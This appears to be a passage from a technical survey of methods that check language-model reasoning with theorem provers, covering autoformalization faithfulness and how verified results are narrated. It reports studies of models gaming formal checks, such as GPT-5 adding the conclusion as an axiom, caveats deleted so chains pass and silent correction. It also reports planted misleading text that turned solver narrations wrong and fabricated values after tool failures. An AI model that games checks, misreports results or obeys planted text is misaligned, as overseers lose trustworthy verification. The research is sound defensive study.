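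Gong and colleagues found that a filter is worthwhile only if most of what it removes is wrong (at least 66% to 94% on their tasks). In the calculation above, only 39% of the answers held back on ProofWriter are wrong, and 20% on BioASQ. Their thresholds don't transfer exactly to other tasks, but these percentages are far below them, so a failed check is a better reason to re-examine an answer than to discard it.

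Precision also counts correct final answers rather than true steps. If the sending model had written that Charlie is at most 15, and a carelessly written premise had let that step pass, the chain would have counted as a success because Charlie does qualify. The receiving model would still have been given a false claim about Charlie. In this study, only the judge's verdicts on the premises measure whether the content of the chains is true.

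### Correcting reasoning from the feedback

When a chain fails, the system can return the error labels, the formulas and the added premises to the model, which then revises its reasoning. This revision needs no training, though the researchers also used passing chains to train a model. The table shows the results before and after revision, in percent.

| | ProofWriter | BioASQ | SARA |
|---|---|---|---|
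| Pass rate | 45.2 → 60.1 | 25.3 → 33.4 | 15.2 → 25.2 |
| Precision | 94.1 → 90.1 | 84.3 → 86.3 | 87.0 → 85.5 |
| Accuracy of all answers | 75.8 → 74.1 | 81.4 → 82.0 | 80.0 → 81.4 |

After revision, many more chains pass, but the answers hardly improve, and on ProofWriter they get slightly worse. For every 1,000 ProofWriter answers, about 149 more pass after revision. About 116 of these (78%) are correct, barely better than the 76% for answers with no check. The number of wrong answers that pass rises from 27 to about 60. On BioASQ, about 93% of the extra answers were correct, but the test included fewer than 30 of them. Including the judge's verdicts in the feedback made no consistent difference.

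Three examples in the paper show how revision changes the text. In one, from ProofWriter, the model wrote that the mouse eats the tiger "and no other eating relationships exist". The system labelled this ungrounded, and the model removed the remark. This was an improvement, because the source contradicts the remark by saying that the rabbit eats the dog. The system missed the contradiction because it compares each step with K, which did not include the sentence about the rabbit.

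The tax question about Alice and Bob shows a drawback. One step was a reasonable caveat that there might be jurisdictional implications but that the text gave no information about geographical limits. The system couldn't translate "might be", so the model deleted the step, and the chain passed. If a system rewards models for removing whatever it can't translate, receiving models will get explanations that sound more certain than the originals.

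The third example is about whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. According to the original reasoning, these channels pass molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass) and therefore also pass large drug molecules, which are heavier than that. Z3 found the contradiction. The model then wrote that channels of one type, Cx43, let large molecules through and that Cx43 channels are connexin hemichannels. This version passed and gave the expected answer, "yes".

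But the conflict is still there. The revised chain keeps the 1,000-dalton limit for all connexin hemichannels and adds the premise that large molecules weigh more than that. These formulas can all be true together only if no large molecules exist. The chain has no premise that any exist, so Z3 finds no contradiction. For the same reason, the limb rule was consistent with "no snake has four limbs" if there were no snakes.

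### Proving only the parts that can be proved

*VeriCoT* rejects a whole chain because of one bad step, even if the answer doesn't need that step. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, keep the steps that a prover accepts and rely on the model's judgment for the rest. Their system works on problems that supply premises P and a hypothesis h. The answer is "true" if h follows from P, "false" if the negation of h follows, and "uncertain" if neither does.

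The system has three stages:

1. A language model writes a series of steps and gives its own verdict. For each step dᵢ, it lists the premises and earlier steps that support it, Sᵢ.
2. A model translates each step together with its supports, and the theorem prover Prover9 tests whether the step follows from them. The system keeps the set of proved steps, D⁺ = {dᵢ : Sᵢ ⊢ dᵢ}.
3. If the model's verdict was "true" or "false", the system returns it unchanged. If it was "uncertain", the prover tries to derive h, and then ¬h, from P and D⁺ together. A proof changes the verdict.

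The researchers tested five recent models, including DeepSeek V4 Flash and Grok 4.3, on four sets of logic problems. The table gives the average accuracy in percent. Logic-LM, an older system that translates the whole problem for a solver, was the strongest competitor on the two hardest sets, FOLIO and ProverQA.

| Method | FOLIO | ProverQA | ProofWriter | PrOntoQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own verdict | 82.3 | 65.0 | 87.4 | 99.9 |
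| Whole problem translated at once | 77.5 | 71.5 | 97.2 | 100 |
| Logic-LM | 83.1 | 73.9 | 81.6 | 97.8 |
| Hybrid | 88.4 | 78.8 | 96.8 | 100 |

The hybrid works because these models often stop too early but rarely commit to a wrong answer. On ProverQA, they answered "uncertain" on about 47% of the problems that had a definite answer and gave the opposite answer on only 1.4%. On the three sets that allow "uncertain" as an answer, the prover accepted 93% of the steps they wrote.

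Much of the gain comes from running the prover on the problems that the model left open. Accuracy on ProverQA was already 77.0% when the prover used only the original premises. Adding the model's proved steps raised accuracy by another 1.8 points there and 1.5 on FOLIO, but slightly lowered it on ProofWriter.

The prover changed 378 verdicts, and 326 of the new ones were right. Of the 52 wrong ones, 41 came from contradictory formulas, often because the translation of "either … or" allowed both options. Since the prover tries to prove h first, a contradiction always produces the verdict "true". Another 28 verdicts also came from contradictory formulas and were right only by luck.

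Testing for contradictions before each change would have raised the precision of the changes on ProverQA from 78% to 96%, but lowered overall accuracy by 1.5 points by removing the lucky guesses. That is a good trade if another model will read the proof.

All four sets supply the premises needed for the answer, apart from occasional background facts. The hybrid has therefore not been tested on the problem that limits *VeriCoT* on BioASQ, where a model must supply much of what the proof needs.

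### What an unproved step should mean to the receiving model

As with whole explanations, a failed proof is weak evidence that a step is wrong, and Canoğlu and Qara don't count it against the step. In one FOLIO problem, the model applied two rules about restaurants to Subway. The prover rejected both steps because no premise said that Subway is a restaurant. The steps were sensible, so a receiving model would have been wrong to conclude they were false.

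But the prover shouldn't use unproved steps as premises either. When the researchers gave it all of the model's steps, including those that had failed, it overturned 89 correct "uncertain" verdicts, up from 19. In 72 of those 89 cases, the premises included at least one failed step. Most of these errors occurred with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model whose steps failed most often.

Any step that depends on an unproved step must also be treated as doubtful. In the Subway problem, three later steps passed because each followed from the steps it cited, even though they ultimately depended on the two rejected ones. On FOLIO, 12.8% of accepted steps cited a rejected step. A program could trace these links and state the missing assumption, changing "Subway has a rating greater than 9" to "If Subway is a restaurant, it has a rating greater than 9". The receiving model could accept this version and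 look up separately whether Subway is a restaurant.

Confident answers need the same care. In another problem, the model was told that Beijing is in northern China and asked whether it is in southern China. It answered "false", but the expected answer was "uncertain". The prover rejected the step from "northern" to "not southern", since no premise rules out an overlap between the two regions, but the system kept the answer because the model was confident.

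Keeping unproved answers makes sense if the goal is accuracy. When the prover was allowed to overrule confident verdicts, it overturned only 13 of 2,500, and more of those changes introduced errors than corrected them. If the goal is to stop errors from spreading, a system can withhold unproved answers without replacing them. The prover confirmed 2,412 of the 2,500 verdicts, so this would have withheld only 88 answers on these problems.

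The share of proved steps is also a rough guide to whether an answer is right, and computing it requires no human labels. On ProofWriter, the models' own verdicts were right 91.3% of the time when every step had a proof and 65.5% when only some did. The gap was much smaller on ProverQA, at 65.3% and 57.1%, because a chain of proved steps can still stop before it reaches the answer. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in another system, where answers that went through the solver were far more reliable than those produced by ordinary reasoning after translation failed.

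Some systems ask other models to check the unproved part. *VERGE* (Singh, Cassel and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims by type. The Z3 solver checks logical, mathematical and temporal claims, while a panel of language models votes on vague, probabilistic and commonsense ones. Both methods helped the model GPT-OSS-120B. Its accuracy on a set of logic puzzles fell from 91.0% to 70.2% without the solver. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields, its accuracy fell from 30.5% to 15.2% when every claim had to go through the solver.

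The trouble starts when the system combines the results into one score. A claim counts 1.0 if Z3 proves it, 0.9 if the panel supports it, 0.7 if it is merely consistent with the context, and 0 if it contradicts the context. With m as the average of these values and σ as their standard deviation, the answer's score is

S = m × max(0.5, 1 − σ / (m + 0.01))

The system can accept an answer if it scores at least 0.75 and its claims are consistent with one another. An answer whose claims all have the panel's support but no proof scores 0.9. An answer with three proved claims and one that is merely possible scores about 0.8, because the formula penalises uneven results. A receiving model that saw only the scores would treat the unproved answer as more reliable.

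Checking each step against its sources would help with the limb rule. The logic that Singh and colleagues use can't express "for all", so general rules go to the panel, whose members may share the sending model's mistake. The researchers warn that people may not notice the difference between "formally proven" and "consensus-supported" claims.

Separate labels for each claim would preserve that difference, but the receiving model may ignore them, as happened when Gong and colleagues marked messages as unverified. It is safer to pass on proved statements with their assumptions, and to include unproved ones only when the receiving model can check them against a source of its own.

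## Testing whether the formal version says what the text said

Every check described so far works on formulas, which a language model usually translates from the text, a step called *autoformalization*. If the translation is wrong, the prover checks a different argument from the one the receiving model will read.

Suppose the sending model writes, "Most tetrapods have four limbs; snakes are tetrapods; so snakes have four limbs." Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow. First-order logic has no symbol for "most", and a careless translator might replace it with "all". The conclusion would then follow from the premises, so the prover would accept a bad argument. The prover receives only the formulas, which don't show that the original text used "most".

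*ProofGate* (2026) audited 635 Lean proofs written by two AI systems. Every proof passed, but when it compared the meaning of the formal statements with the original wording, it flagged 15.2% of the statements in one test set as misaligned.

### Why a translation has to keep the errors

A mistranslation can also turn a false sentence into a true formula. When "some" replaced "all" in the limb rule, the program approved the false sentence.

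Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, use the term *silent correction* for translating a false statement into a true formula. The opposite failure, translating a true statement into a false formula, is *error induction*. Someone building a library of true theorems may welcome a translator that corrects mistakes, but in a checker, silent correction hides the faulty steps that the check is supposed to find.

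### A taxonomy of errors

Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, sort translation errors into four categories. The examples here are about snakes.

| Category | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | A formula has the wrong connective, negation, quantifier, direction, scope, predicate, name or order of arguments | "All snakes are tetrapods" becomes "all tetrapods are snakes" |
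| Fabrication | An axiom has no basis in the text, or is simply the conclusion | The text says only that snakes are tetrapods, but the axioms include "snakes have four limbs" |
| Omission | A premise is missing, or a rule has lost its condition | "All tetrapods with wings can fly" becomes "all tetrapods can fly" |
| Contradiction | The translation makes the axioms inconsistent | The axioms say both that Monty is a snake and that Monty is not |

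Kim and colleagues use the term *formalization gaming* for errors that allow a proof when a faithful translation would not. The definition depends only on the outcome, so it doesn't require intent to cheat.

Fabrication is not always easy to distinguish from ordinary reading. In the earlier problem about Beijing, the dataset's answer is "uncertain", but Kim and colleagues think it should be "false", an answer that assumes northern and southern China don't overlap. In a study of real contracts, *Know Your Limits* (2026) found that language models often relied on assumptions not in the input.

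### Do models bend the translation to get a proof?

Kim and colleagues gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 303 logic problems in English (203 from FOLIO and 100 from Multi-LogiEval). The models wrote axioms, a theorem and a proof in Lean, and could revise their work in response to error messages. The researchers ran each condition three times.

In the first approach, a model wrote everything in a single pass. In some runs it chose its own answer, and in others it had to prove a given answer or report failure. For every problem, the researchers requested proofs of both "true" and "false". A faithful translation of consistent premises can support at most one of these. Some prompts also hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

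The researchers found no systematic gaming. When the models chose their own answers, 94% to 98% of their "true" and "false" verdicts were right, and when they had to prove the wrong answer, they mostly reported failure. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.5, examined 124 wrong answers that had working proofs and classed 95 of the translations as faithful. The hint may have had some effect, since the judge found unfaithful translations in 17 of 49 wrong answers with the hint and 12 of 75 without it.

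A few problems had proofs of both an answer and its opposite. On FOLIO, this was mostly because the problems themselves were contradictory. One says both that James works in the lab and that he doesn't. Such a pair of proofs is a useful warning, but the error may be in the original text rather than in the formal version.

In the second approach, a model first wrote the axioms and the theorem, leaving the proof blank. It then received this formal version and the English text, and had to fill in the proof without changing anything else.

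GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. Two of these runs involved faulty problems. In the other 105, the judge found that GPT-5 most often added the conclusion itself (59 cases), followed by general knowledge (17), invented facts (13) and contradictions (12). GPT-5 seems to have added axioms in response to difficulty. On problems where it did so in only some runs, those runs took 2.06 attempts on average, compared with 1.31 for the others.

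DeepSeek-R1 changed or added axioms in only two runs. Its errors were in the first stage. In one such case, the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, according to the text, and the question is whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. A proof needs a rule that connects winning in a place with winning at the event held there.

- **GPT-5** translated the premise correctly, as a statement about a place. It couldn't prove the conclusion, so it added the conclusion as an axiom. Its final answer was still "uncertain", because it recognised that the axiom was not legitimate.
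- **DeepSeek-R1** translated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning had noted that this reading would make the theorem trivial. The proof succeeded, and the answer was "true", as the dataset expected.

A program can catch GPT-5's error by comparing the two stages, because the extra axiom appears only in the second. It can also prevent the error by running the proof with the original axioms, so that Lean rejects any proof that needs another one. Neither method helps with DeepSeek-R1's error, which is in the first stage and carries over unchanged to the second. Finding it requires comparing the formal version with the English text, and the judge model that compared them missed the error.

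The judge missed a simpler error in a single-pass run, where DeepSeek-R1 translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. When the researchers checked 50 of the judge's verdicts by hand, they found six errors it had missed and correct translations it had flagged. The finding of no systematic gaming therefore covers only errors that these methods could detect. We also can't tell from the study how often DeepSeek-R1 hides a gap by mistranslating a premise.

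### Counting errors by hand

Quan and colleagues had people check the formulas that Explanation-Refiner and versions of Faithful-Refiner produced for three kinds of error: variable errors, wrong implications and wrong quantifiers. For each model, they sampled 100 Isabelle files from all rounds of the refinement loop. Isabelle can detect variable errors but not the other two kinds. Each cell gives the percentages for variables, implications and quantifiers, in that order.

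| System and model | e-SNLI | QASC | WorldTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation-Refiner, GPT-4o | 9 / 3 / 6 | 18 / 9 / 18 | 33 / 8 / 16 |
| Explanation-Refiner, DeepSeek-V3 | 27 / 3 / 10 | 34 / 9 / 25 | 44 / 23 / 31 |
| Faithful-Refiner without quantifier check, GPT-4o | 9 / 2 / 10 | 13 / 2 / 23 | 38 / 6 / 19 |
| Faithful-Refiner without quantifier check, DeepSeek-V3 | 25 / 5 / 16 | 31 / 14 / 35 | 32 / 11 / 38 |
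| Faithful-Refiner without syntax repair, GPT-4o | 16 / 1 / 3 | 38 / 3 / 7 | 56 / 3 / 16 |
| Faithful-Refiner without syntax repair, DeepSeek-V3 | 38 / 4 / 11 | 51 / 9 / 15 | 67 / 21 / 27 |

The count has no row for the complete Faithful-Refiner, so it doesn't show how many errors the full system makes. The paper prints increases next to the reduced versions, but it measures them from the row labelled Explanation-Refiner, which is a different system.

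Comparing the two reduced versions is more informative. The one without syntax repair still had the quantifier check, and it made fewer quantifier errors than the other in all six comparisons. With DeepSeek-V3 on QASC, the error rate was 15% with the check and 35% without it. But even with the check, 27% of DeepSeek-V3's WorldTree files had quantifier errors. These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably do better.

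### Translating back and comparing

One way to check the formulas without human readers is to translate them back into English. Quan and colleagues did this with a rule-based program and measured how similar the result was to the original sentence, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match. For "The boy is inside of the building", a complete formula scored 0.93 and one that left out the building still scored 0.81, so losing a key detail lowered the score only slightly. The reconstructed sentences in this example also had no words for quantifiers, so the measure might not distinguish "all tetrapods" from "some tetrapods".

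Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, compare formulas instead of sentences:

1. A language model translates the text into a formula, F₁.
2. In a separate call, a model translates F₁ back into English without seeing the original text.
3. In a third call, a model translates this English into a new formula, F₂.
4. Z3 looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the translation passes.

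The test covered 150 traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules from Texas law. Every call used a fixed list of predicates for the subject, so that both formulas would use the same names.

When a rule fails, a model examines both texts and both formulas, identifies the first step that lost meaning and explains what went wrong. A model then redoes that step, and the system repeats the steps after it. The system can do this up to three times. The researchers compared this method with redoing a random step and with starting again. The table shows the percentage of rules that passed.

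| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step | Diagnosed step, with Claude diagnosing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.7 | 66.7 | 64.7 | 85.3 | (same) |
| Traffic, GPT-5.2 | 61.3 | 78.7 | 84.7 | 82.7 | 90.7 |
| Wildlife, Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.3 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 85.7 | (same) |
| Wildlife, GPT-5.2 | 67.1 | 77.6 | 85.5 | 78.9 | 94.7 |

Diagnosis helped only when it was reliable. GPT-5.2 placed the fault in the first step in 83% of its traffic diagnoses and 97% of its wildlife diagnoses. Most of this came from the prompt's instruction to check the steps in order and stop at the first fault. When the instruction was to consider all the steps together, the rates fell to 9% and 16%.

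To test whether rules that pass the round trip keep their meaning, the researchers had a separate model compare each original rule with its back-translation. They counted a rule as drifted if the model judged the two texts unrelated or contradictory. After diagnosed repair, rules that failed the round trip drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as often as rules that passed, but about 16% of passing rules still drifted.

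One of the researchers also read 25 of Claude's formulas without knowing which had passed. Of the 14 that passed, 13 were faithful and one had a minor error. Of the 11 that failed, eight were faithful and three had minor errors. The sample is too small to rule out chance, but it suggests that many failures are false alarms.

The repairs seem to improve the pass rate much more than they improve the translations. There were 453 cases, one for each model's attempt at each rule. Before repair, 258 passed and 86 had drifted. After diagnosed repair, 378 passed, but 80 had still drifted. One reason is that Claude attributed the failure to the third step in more than half of its diagnoses. That step exists only for the test, so redoing it doesn't change F₁.

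The test can also miss errors made in the first step, because only that step uses the original text. If it turns "most tetrapods" into "all tetrapods", an accurate second step writes "All tetrapods have four limbs", and an accurate third step produces the same formula again, so the wrong translation passes. If the first step drops a condition, the later steps will usually leave it out too. More accurate models in the second and third steps would make these errors more likely to pass.

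The round trip probably still predicts drift because a rule that is hard to translate in one step is hard to translate in the others. For example, some rules include exceptions that suspend a duty under certain conditions. The back-translation turned the exception into a positive statement, which the third step then translated with the opposite meaning.

To catch "all" in place of "most", a system has to compare the back-translation with the original text. If all tetrapods have four limbs, then most do, but the reverse doesn't follow. Checking whether each sentence implies the other should therefore show that the formula is too strong. A solver can't do this check on English sentences, so it depends on a language model.

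### Changing a true statement into a false one

The traditional way to test a translator is to compare its output with human translations, but these need testing too. *Ground False* (2026) audited 367 formal statements from ProofNet, a mathematics benchmark, and found that 28% were false and another 27% were not false but were unfaithful to the source.

Cornish and colleagues test a translator without reference translations. They take a correct step in a mathematical solution, alter it to make it false, and translate both versions. A prover then tries to prove and to refute each formula. If the translator is faithful, the formula for the original step is true and the one for the altered step is false.

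They took 12,784 steps from solutions that people had marked as correct, and GPT-5.2 altered each one. Three models judged that 97.8% of the alterations had worked. People checked a sample of 219 and agreed with one of the judges 95.9% of the time. The altered steps exposed several kinds of silent correction:

| Altered step | Translator | What the formal version did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 54 = 118 | StepFun | Stated the correct result, 108 |
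| The line segment is 12 units long (it should be 13) | GPT-5.2 | Stated only that 12 = 12 |
| Change = amount paid + total cost | Claude Opus 4.7 | Assumed this equation in order to prove it |
| If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (it should be 45) | Kimina | Made x a natural number |

The last one is the hardest to spot. No natural number x satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the assumption is never true and any conclusion follows from it. For the original step, with 45, Kimina had correctly allowed x to be any real number.

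The benchmark combines three kinds of failure into one score. Let e be the share of correct steps whose formulas the prover refutes, s the share of altered steps whose formulas it proves, and f the share of all steps for which the translator produces no usable formula. Half the steps are correct and half are altered, so the share of unfaithful translations is at least about

½e + ½s + f

It is a lower bound because the prover sometimes fails to settle a formula either way, and those cases don't count as failures.

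Cornish and colleagues tested four models trained specifically to translate into Lean (Goedel, Herald, Kimina and StepFun) and four general-purpose models. All the specialised models often corrected errors silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also made the most silent corrections on the three harder sets of problems. The researchers suggest that this is a side effect of training models to produce provable statements.

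Goedel still had the best overall score of the four because it rarely failed to produce a formula. Anyone choosing a translator for a checker should therefore look at s separately from the overall score.

The general-purpose models made far fewer silent corrections. Part of their advantage may come from the prompt, which told them not to correct mistakes and gave examples of false statements with faithful translations. Any system that uses such a model can easily include the same instructions and examples.

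A good score doesn't show that a translation kept the meaning. A translator that wrote "0 = 0" for every true step and "0 = 1" for every false one would get a perfect score, even though its formulas kept none of the content. The test also requires statements known to be true, so it is better for choosing a translator in advance than for checking a new explanation.

### Testing what follows from a formula

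*The Faithfulness Gap* (Mohammad and Sheikh, 2026) describes a test for individual statements. It relies on the idea that two statements mean the same thing if they imply, and are implied by, the same statements. A language model reads the original text, writes test statements called probes, and predicts how each should relate to a correct translation. A model then translates the probes, and a prover checks whether they relate to the actual translation as predicted.

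For "Most tetrapods have four limbs", one probe could be "If snakes are tetrapods, snakes have four limbs". This shouldn't follow from the sentence, but it does follow from the formula with "all" in place of "most", so the probe exposes the error. The system needs to check both what follows from the formula and what the formula follows from, because a formula that is too strong still implies everything it should, and one that is too weak still follows from everything it should.

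The most useful probes test for a particular mistake. To build one, the system makes a wrong version of the text by a fixed rule, such as dropping a condition, and asks the model for statements that would distinguish the two versions.

On 2,183 pairs of English and Lean statements in mathematics, the method detected 89.6% of the unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3.0% of the faithful ones. A judge model detected 63.3%, and checking only that Lean accepted the statement detected 41.2%. At the method's rates, if 200 of 1,000 translations were unfaithful, it would accept about 21 of them and 776 faithful ones, so 2.6% of the accepted translations would be unfaithful. If errors were independent, an explanation with ten accepted statements would have a 23% chance of containing at least one unfaithful translation.

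More probes help only up to a point. If each probe independently has a probability α of exposing an error, then

k ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ)

probes are enough to reduce the chance of missing it to δ. Mohammad and Sheikh estimate that α is between 0.31 and 0.62, depending on the type of error. At 0.31, 15 probes should catch 99% of errors. The measured detection rate is lower, so some errors must be much harder to expose than the average, or the prover fails to settle the probes that would reveal them.

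The method also can't detect differences in notation that don't affect what is provable. The model that writes the probes has to interpret the text correctly. If it treats "most" as "all", the wrong formula will pass its probes. The results come from mathematics, where Lean has a large library of definitions, so the method may work less well for explanations of other subjects, such as snakes or tax law.

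### An order for the tests

The cheapest tests should come first. Comparing two formulas with Z3 took less than a second in the Texas study, while Mohammad and Sheikh allow the prover up to 30 seconds for each probe. A practical order would be:

1. **Choose the translator.** Before using a model, test it on correct and altered statements from the same subject. Reject it if it often corrects errors, and tell it explicitly to preserve them.
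2. **Translate twice.** Give two different models the original text and the same list of predicates, then compare their formulas. This catches ambiguous sentences. In the study by Kim and colleagues, "Someone either advertises cleverly or offers discounts" became a statement about someone in one run and about everyone in another.
3. **Look for empty proofs.** Test whether the axioms contradict one another, whether the conclusion appears among them without being in the text, and whether anything can satisfy the assumptions.
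4. **Translate back.** Use a model that has not seen the original text, and compare its sentence with the original in both directions.
5. **Probe the formula.** Concentrate on likely mistakes, such as "all" for "most", "would" for "can", or a missing condition.
6. **Lock the axioms.** Only then search for a proof, and check the finished proof against the locked version.

Passing all these checks means that two models read the explanation the same way, its proof doesn't depend on a contradiction or an added axiom, and several attempts to find a change in meaning failed. This is good evidence that the translation is faithful, but not a guarantee, because the checks still rely on language models to read the text, and they may misread it in the same way. None of these studies measured how many errors would get through all the checks.

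## Turning checked statements back into text

A prover works on formulas, but the receiving model usually reads prose. If an explanation passed every check unchanged, a system can forward the original sentences. It needs new text if a repair changed the formulas, if the prover derived a new conclusion, or if the receiving model gets only a summary. A language model usually writes this text after the last formal check, so any mistake in it goes straight to the receiving model.

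Suppose a system has confirmed that most tetrapods have four limbs, using a formal language that can express "most". A model then summarises the result as "Tetrapods have four limbs". The receiving model interprets this as a claim about all tetrapods and infers that snakes have four limbs. Omitting "most" from the summary reintroduces the original error, even though the formal work was correct.

### How "most" becomes "all"

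Models often broaden claims in this way. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the scientific texts they summarised. The most common change was replacing a claim that had a quantity with a *generic*, a general statement with no word such as "some" or "most". For medical articles, the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human experts'.

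Asking models to avoid inaccuracies often made broad generalisations more common in their summaries. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad generalisation. When DeepSeek summarised all 100, 46 of its summaries contained one with a simple prompt, and 87 did with a prompt to avoid inaccuracies. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the number fell from 31 with the simple prompt to 24 with the accuracy prompt.

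Models also interpret generics broadly. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, asked 432 people and two models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, how widely research findings applied. Laypeople thought the generic versions applied more widely than most scientists did, and the models' ratings were higher still. A sending model could therefore write "Tetrapods have four limbs" to mean "most", and a receiving model could interpret it as "all".

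Newer systems still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) tested seven systems that write research reports. In every system and on every dataset, at least 22% of the main claims were materially stronger or broader than the cited documents justified. For Gemini Deep Research, the figure was 85% to 93%. A language model did the scoring. Combining many documents is also harder than restating one formula, so the rates for checked statements may be much lower.

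### The narration gap

Huang and Deng (2026), in *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops*, studied a simpler case, in which a model only has to report a yes-or-no result. They divide the work into formalization (a model translates the question into a formula), decision (a solver returns a verdict) and *narration* (a model turns the verdict into an answer). The narration gap is the unchecked step between the verdict and the answer. If v is the verdict, ρ(v) the answer that follows from it, and ê(a) the conclusion stated in the text a, the narration is faithful when

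ê(a) = ρ(v)

The questions were about whether a system had a certain property. Z3 searched for a counterexample, so the answer was "no" if it found one and "yes" if it ruled one out. The formulas had only 8 or 10 variables, so the researchers could confirm every verdict without Z3. Five open models with 8 to 20 billion parameters then received the question, the formula and the verdict. They had to explain the result, restate the verdict and give a conclusion.

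When the prompt contained nothing misleading, only Llama-3.1-8B made mistakes, reversing the answer in 4 of 240 cases. The researchers then added misleading text to the formula or to a note beside the verdict.

| Condition | Wrong conclusions |
|---|---|
| Misleading text | 61% |
| Misleading text, with a warning in the model's instructions | 14% |
| Text written to get around the warning | 22% or 43%, depending on the text |
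| A program prints the answer that follows from the verdict | 0%, by design |

A model that resisted one kind of pressure could still be vulnerable to another. In a separate test, when a user claimed to have worked out the opposite answer by hand, gpt-oss-20B never contradicted the verified verdict, while Llama did so 62% of the time. Yet gpt-oss-20B was the most vulnerable to planted text, reaching wrong conclusions 91% of the time before the warning and 26% after it.

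In 57% of the wrong answers without a warning, the model restated the verdict correctly and then drew the opposite conclusion. A monitor that checks only the restated verdict would miss these cases, and one that checks only whether the conclusion agrees with the restated verdict would miss the rest, where both were wrong. A reliable monitor has to compare the conclusion with the solver's actual verdict. But a program that can do this can also print the correct conclusion itself, as Huang and Deng recommend.

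Misleading text can also get into a prompt without an attacker. If a system rejects an explanation but leaves it in the prompt next to the verdict, the rejected reasoning might influence the summary. Huang and Deng tested planted text and pressure from users, so their results don't show how often an accidental error would have this effect. Their models were also small, and stronger ones might do better.

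Having a program print the answer keeps the model from misstating it, but the model's explanation can still contain errors. For example, the program can print "It does not follow that snakes have four limbs" below a paragraph in which the model wrongly states that all tetrapods have four limbs.

A solver may also run out of time and return no verdict, which the model then has to report. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi and Kenzhebayev, 2026) tested 1,024 cases in which a tool returned nothing usable. In 14.10% of responses, the model stated a value that the tool's output did not support, or declined to answer and gave an invented reason. When the model first had to write a status line of "OK" or "FAILED", the rate fell to 0.87%. A message about a proof could include a similar line, with "no result" as an option.

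### Rebuilding the certificate from the text

To check a whole explanation, a system can test whether a reader could recover the formal result from the text alone. Rodriguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates*, built such a system at J.P. Morgan. A *certificate* is a record that lets a program confirm a solver's result, such as the path by which a process reaches a certain state. The system has three steps:

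1. A small neural network turns the certificate C into an explanation in English. It copies the names of states directly from the certificate, which prevents misspelled or invented names.
2. A second network reads only the explanation and builds a new certificate, C′.
3. A program extracts the facts from both certificates, F(C) and F(C′), and compares them.

If the explanation adds a sanctions check that isn't on the path, the second network will probably include it in C′, and the comparison will fail. Unlike round-trip tests of translation into logic, which start from English, this cycle starts and ends with formal records, so a program can compare them exactly.

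Ideally the two certificates are equivalent, but the published test is looser. An explanation passes if

F(C′) ⊆ F(C)

which means that the rebuilt certificate contains no fact missing from the original. The test therefore allows omissions, which is reasonable for a long path whose middle steps don't matter. For the tetrapod statement it would be dangerous, because losing "most" is itself an omission. A system that passes explanations between models should require F(C′) = F(C), at least for quantities, conditions and negations.

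The researchers tested the system on 420 certificates of six kinds from financial compliance, with 207 named states such as "SanctionsScreening". They compared it with pairs of large language models in which one wrote the explanation and the other rebuilt the certificate.

| Method | Explanations that passed |
|---|---|
| Trained networks, best single setting | 61.7% |
| Trained networks, choosing among 37 settings | 90.0% |
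| The same, with sentence patterns not seen in training | 82.4% |
| Best pair of language models (Claude Opus 4.5 in both roles) | 76.1% |

The trained networks beat the language models only when allowed to try several versions of an explanation and keep the one from which the second network recovered the most. The language models had one attempt at each certificate. More attempts might have helped them too, though with much more computation.

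Most of the 42 failures were small. In 20 of them, the explanation gave a state the wrong role, for example by placing it in the wrong part of a proof. Another 14 left out states, which led the second network to rebuild the certificate incorrectly, and 8 misdescribed the certificate's structure. A system can withhold explanations that fail, so it matters more how many of the explanations that pass are faithful.

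The researchers treat 90% as a lower bound because the second network also failed on 3.6% of the reference explanations. But that network could also err in the other direction, by recovering the right certificate from a misleading text. Because the two networks trained together, they might even have developed a private code. Shuffling the words cut the pass rate from 61.7% to 6.2%, which suggests that the second network was reading the sentences.

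An ambiguous explanation can still pass the check. If the reader interprets "Tetrapods have four limbs" as "most", the explanation passes, but a receiving model may still interpret it as "all". The pairs of language models showed a related problem, with an average pass rate of about 74% when the same model wrote and read the explanations and 70% when two different models did. The model that will receive the explanation is therefore probably the best one to rebuild the certificate.

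The method works only for certificates of a known form, because someone has to specify which facts to compare for each kind. The published list covers states, their order and their roles but omits the yes-or-no verdict, so a reversed verdict might pass. The networks also have a fixed vocabulary of 543 words and symbols, so they need retraining for every new field. They did worse on certificates with more than about 15 states in three or more sequences, and the researchers left out one kind of certificate that requires counting.

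### Text with pointers to data

An earlier approach, SymGen, controls individual values in a text. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) gave a language model a table of data and asked it to write a cell's name in place of its value. In a basketball report, for example, the model writes "visitor.city", and a program replaces this with "Portland". Readers can then hover over the word to see which cell it came from.

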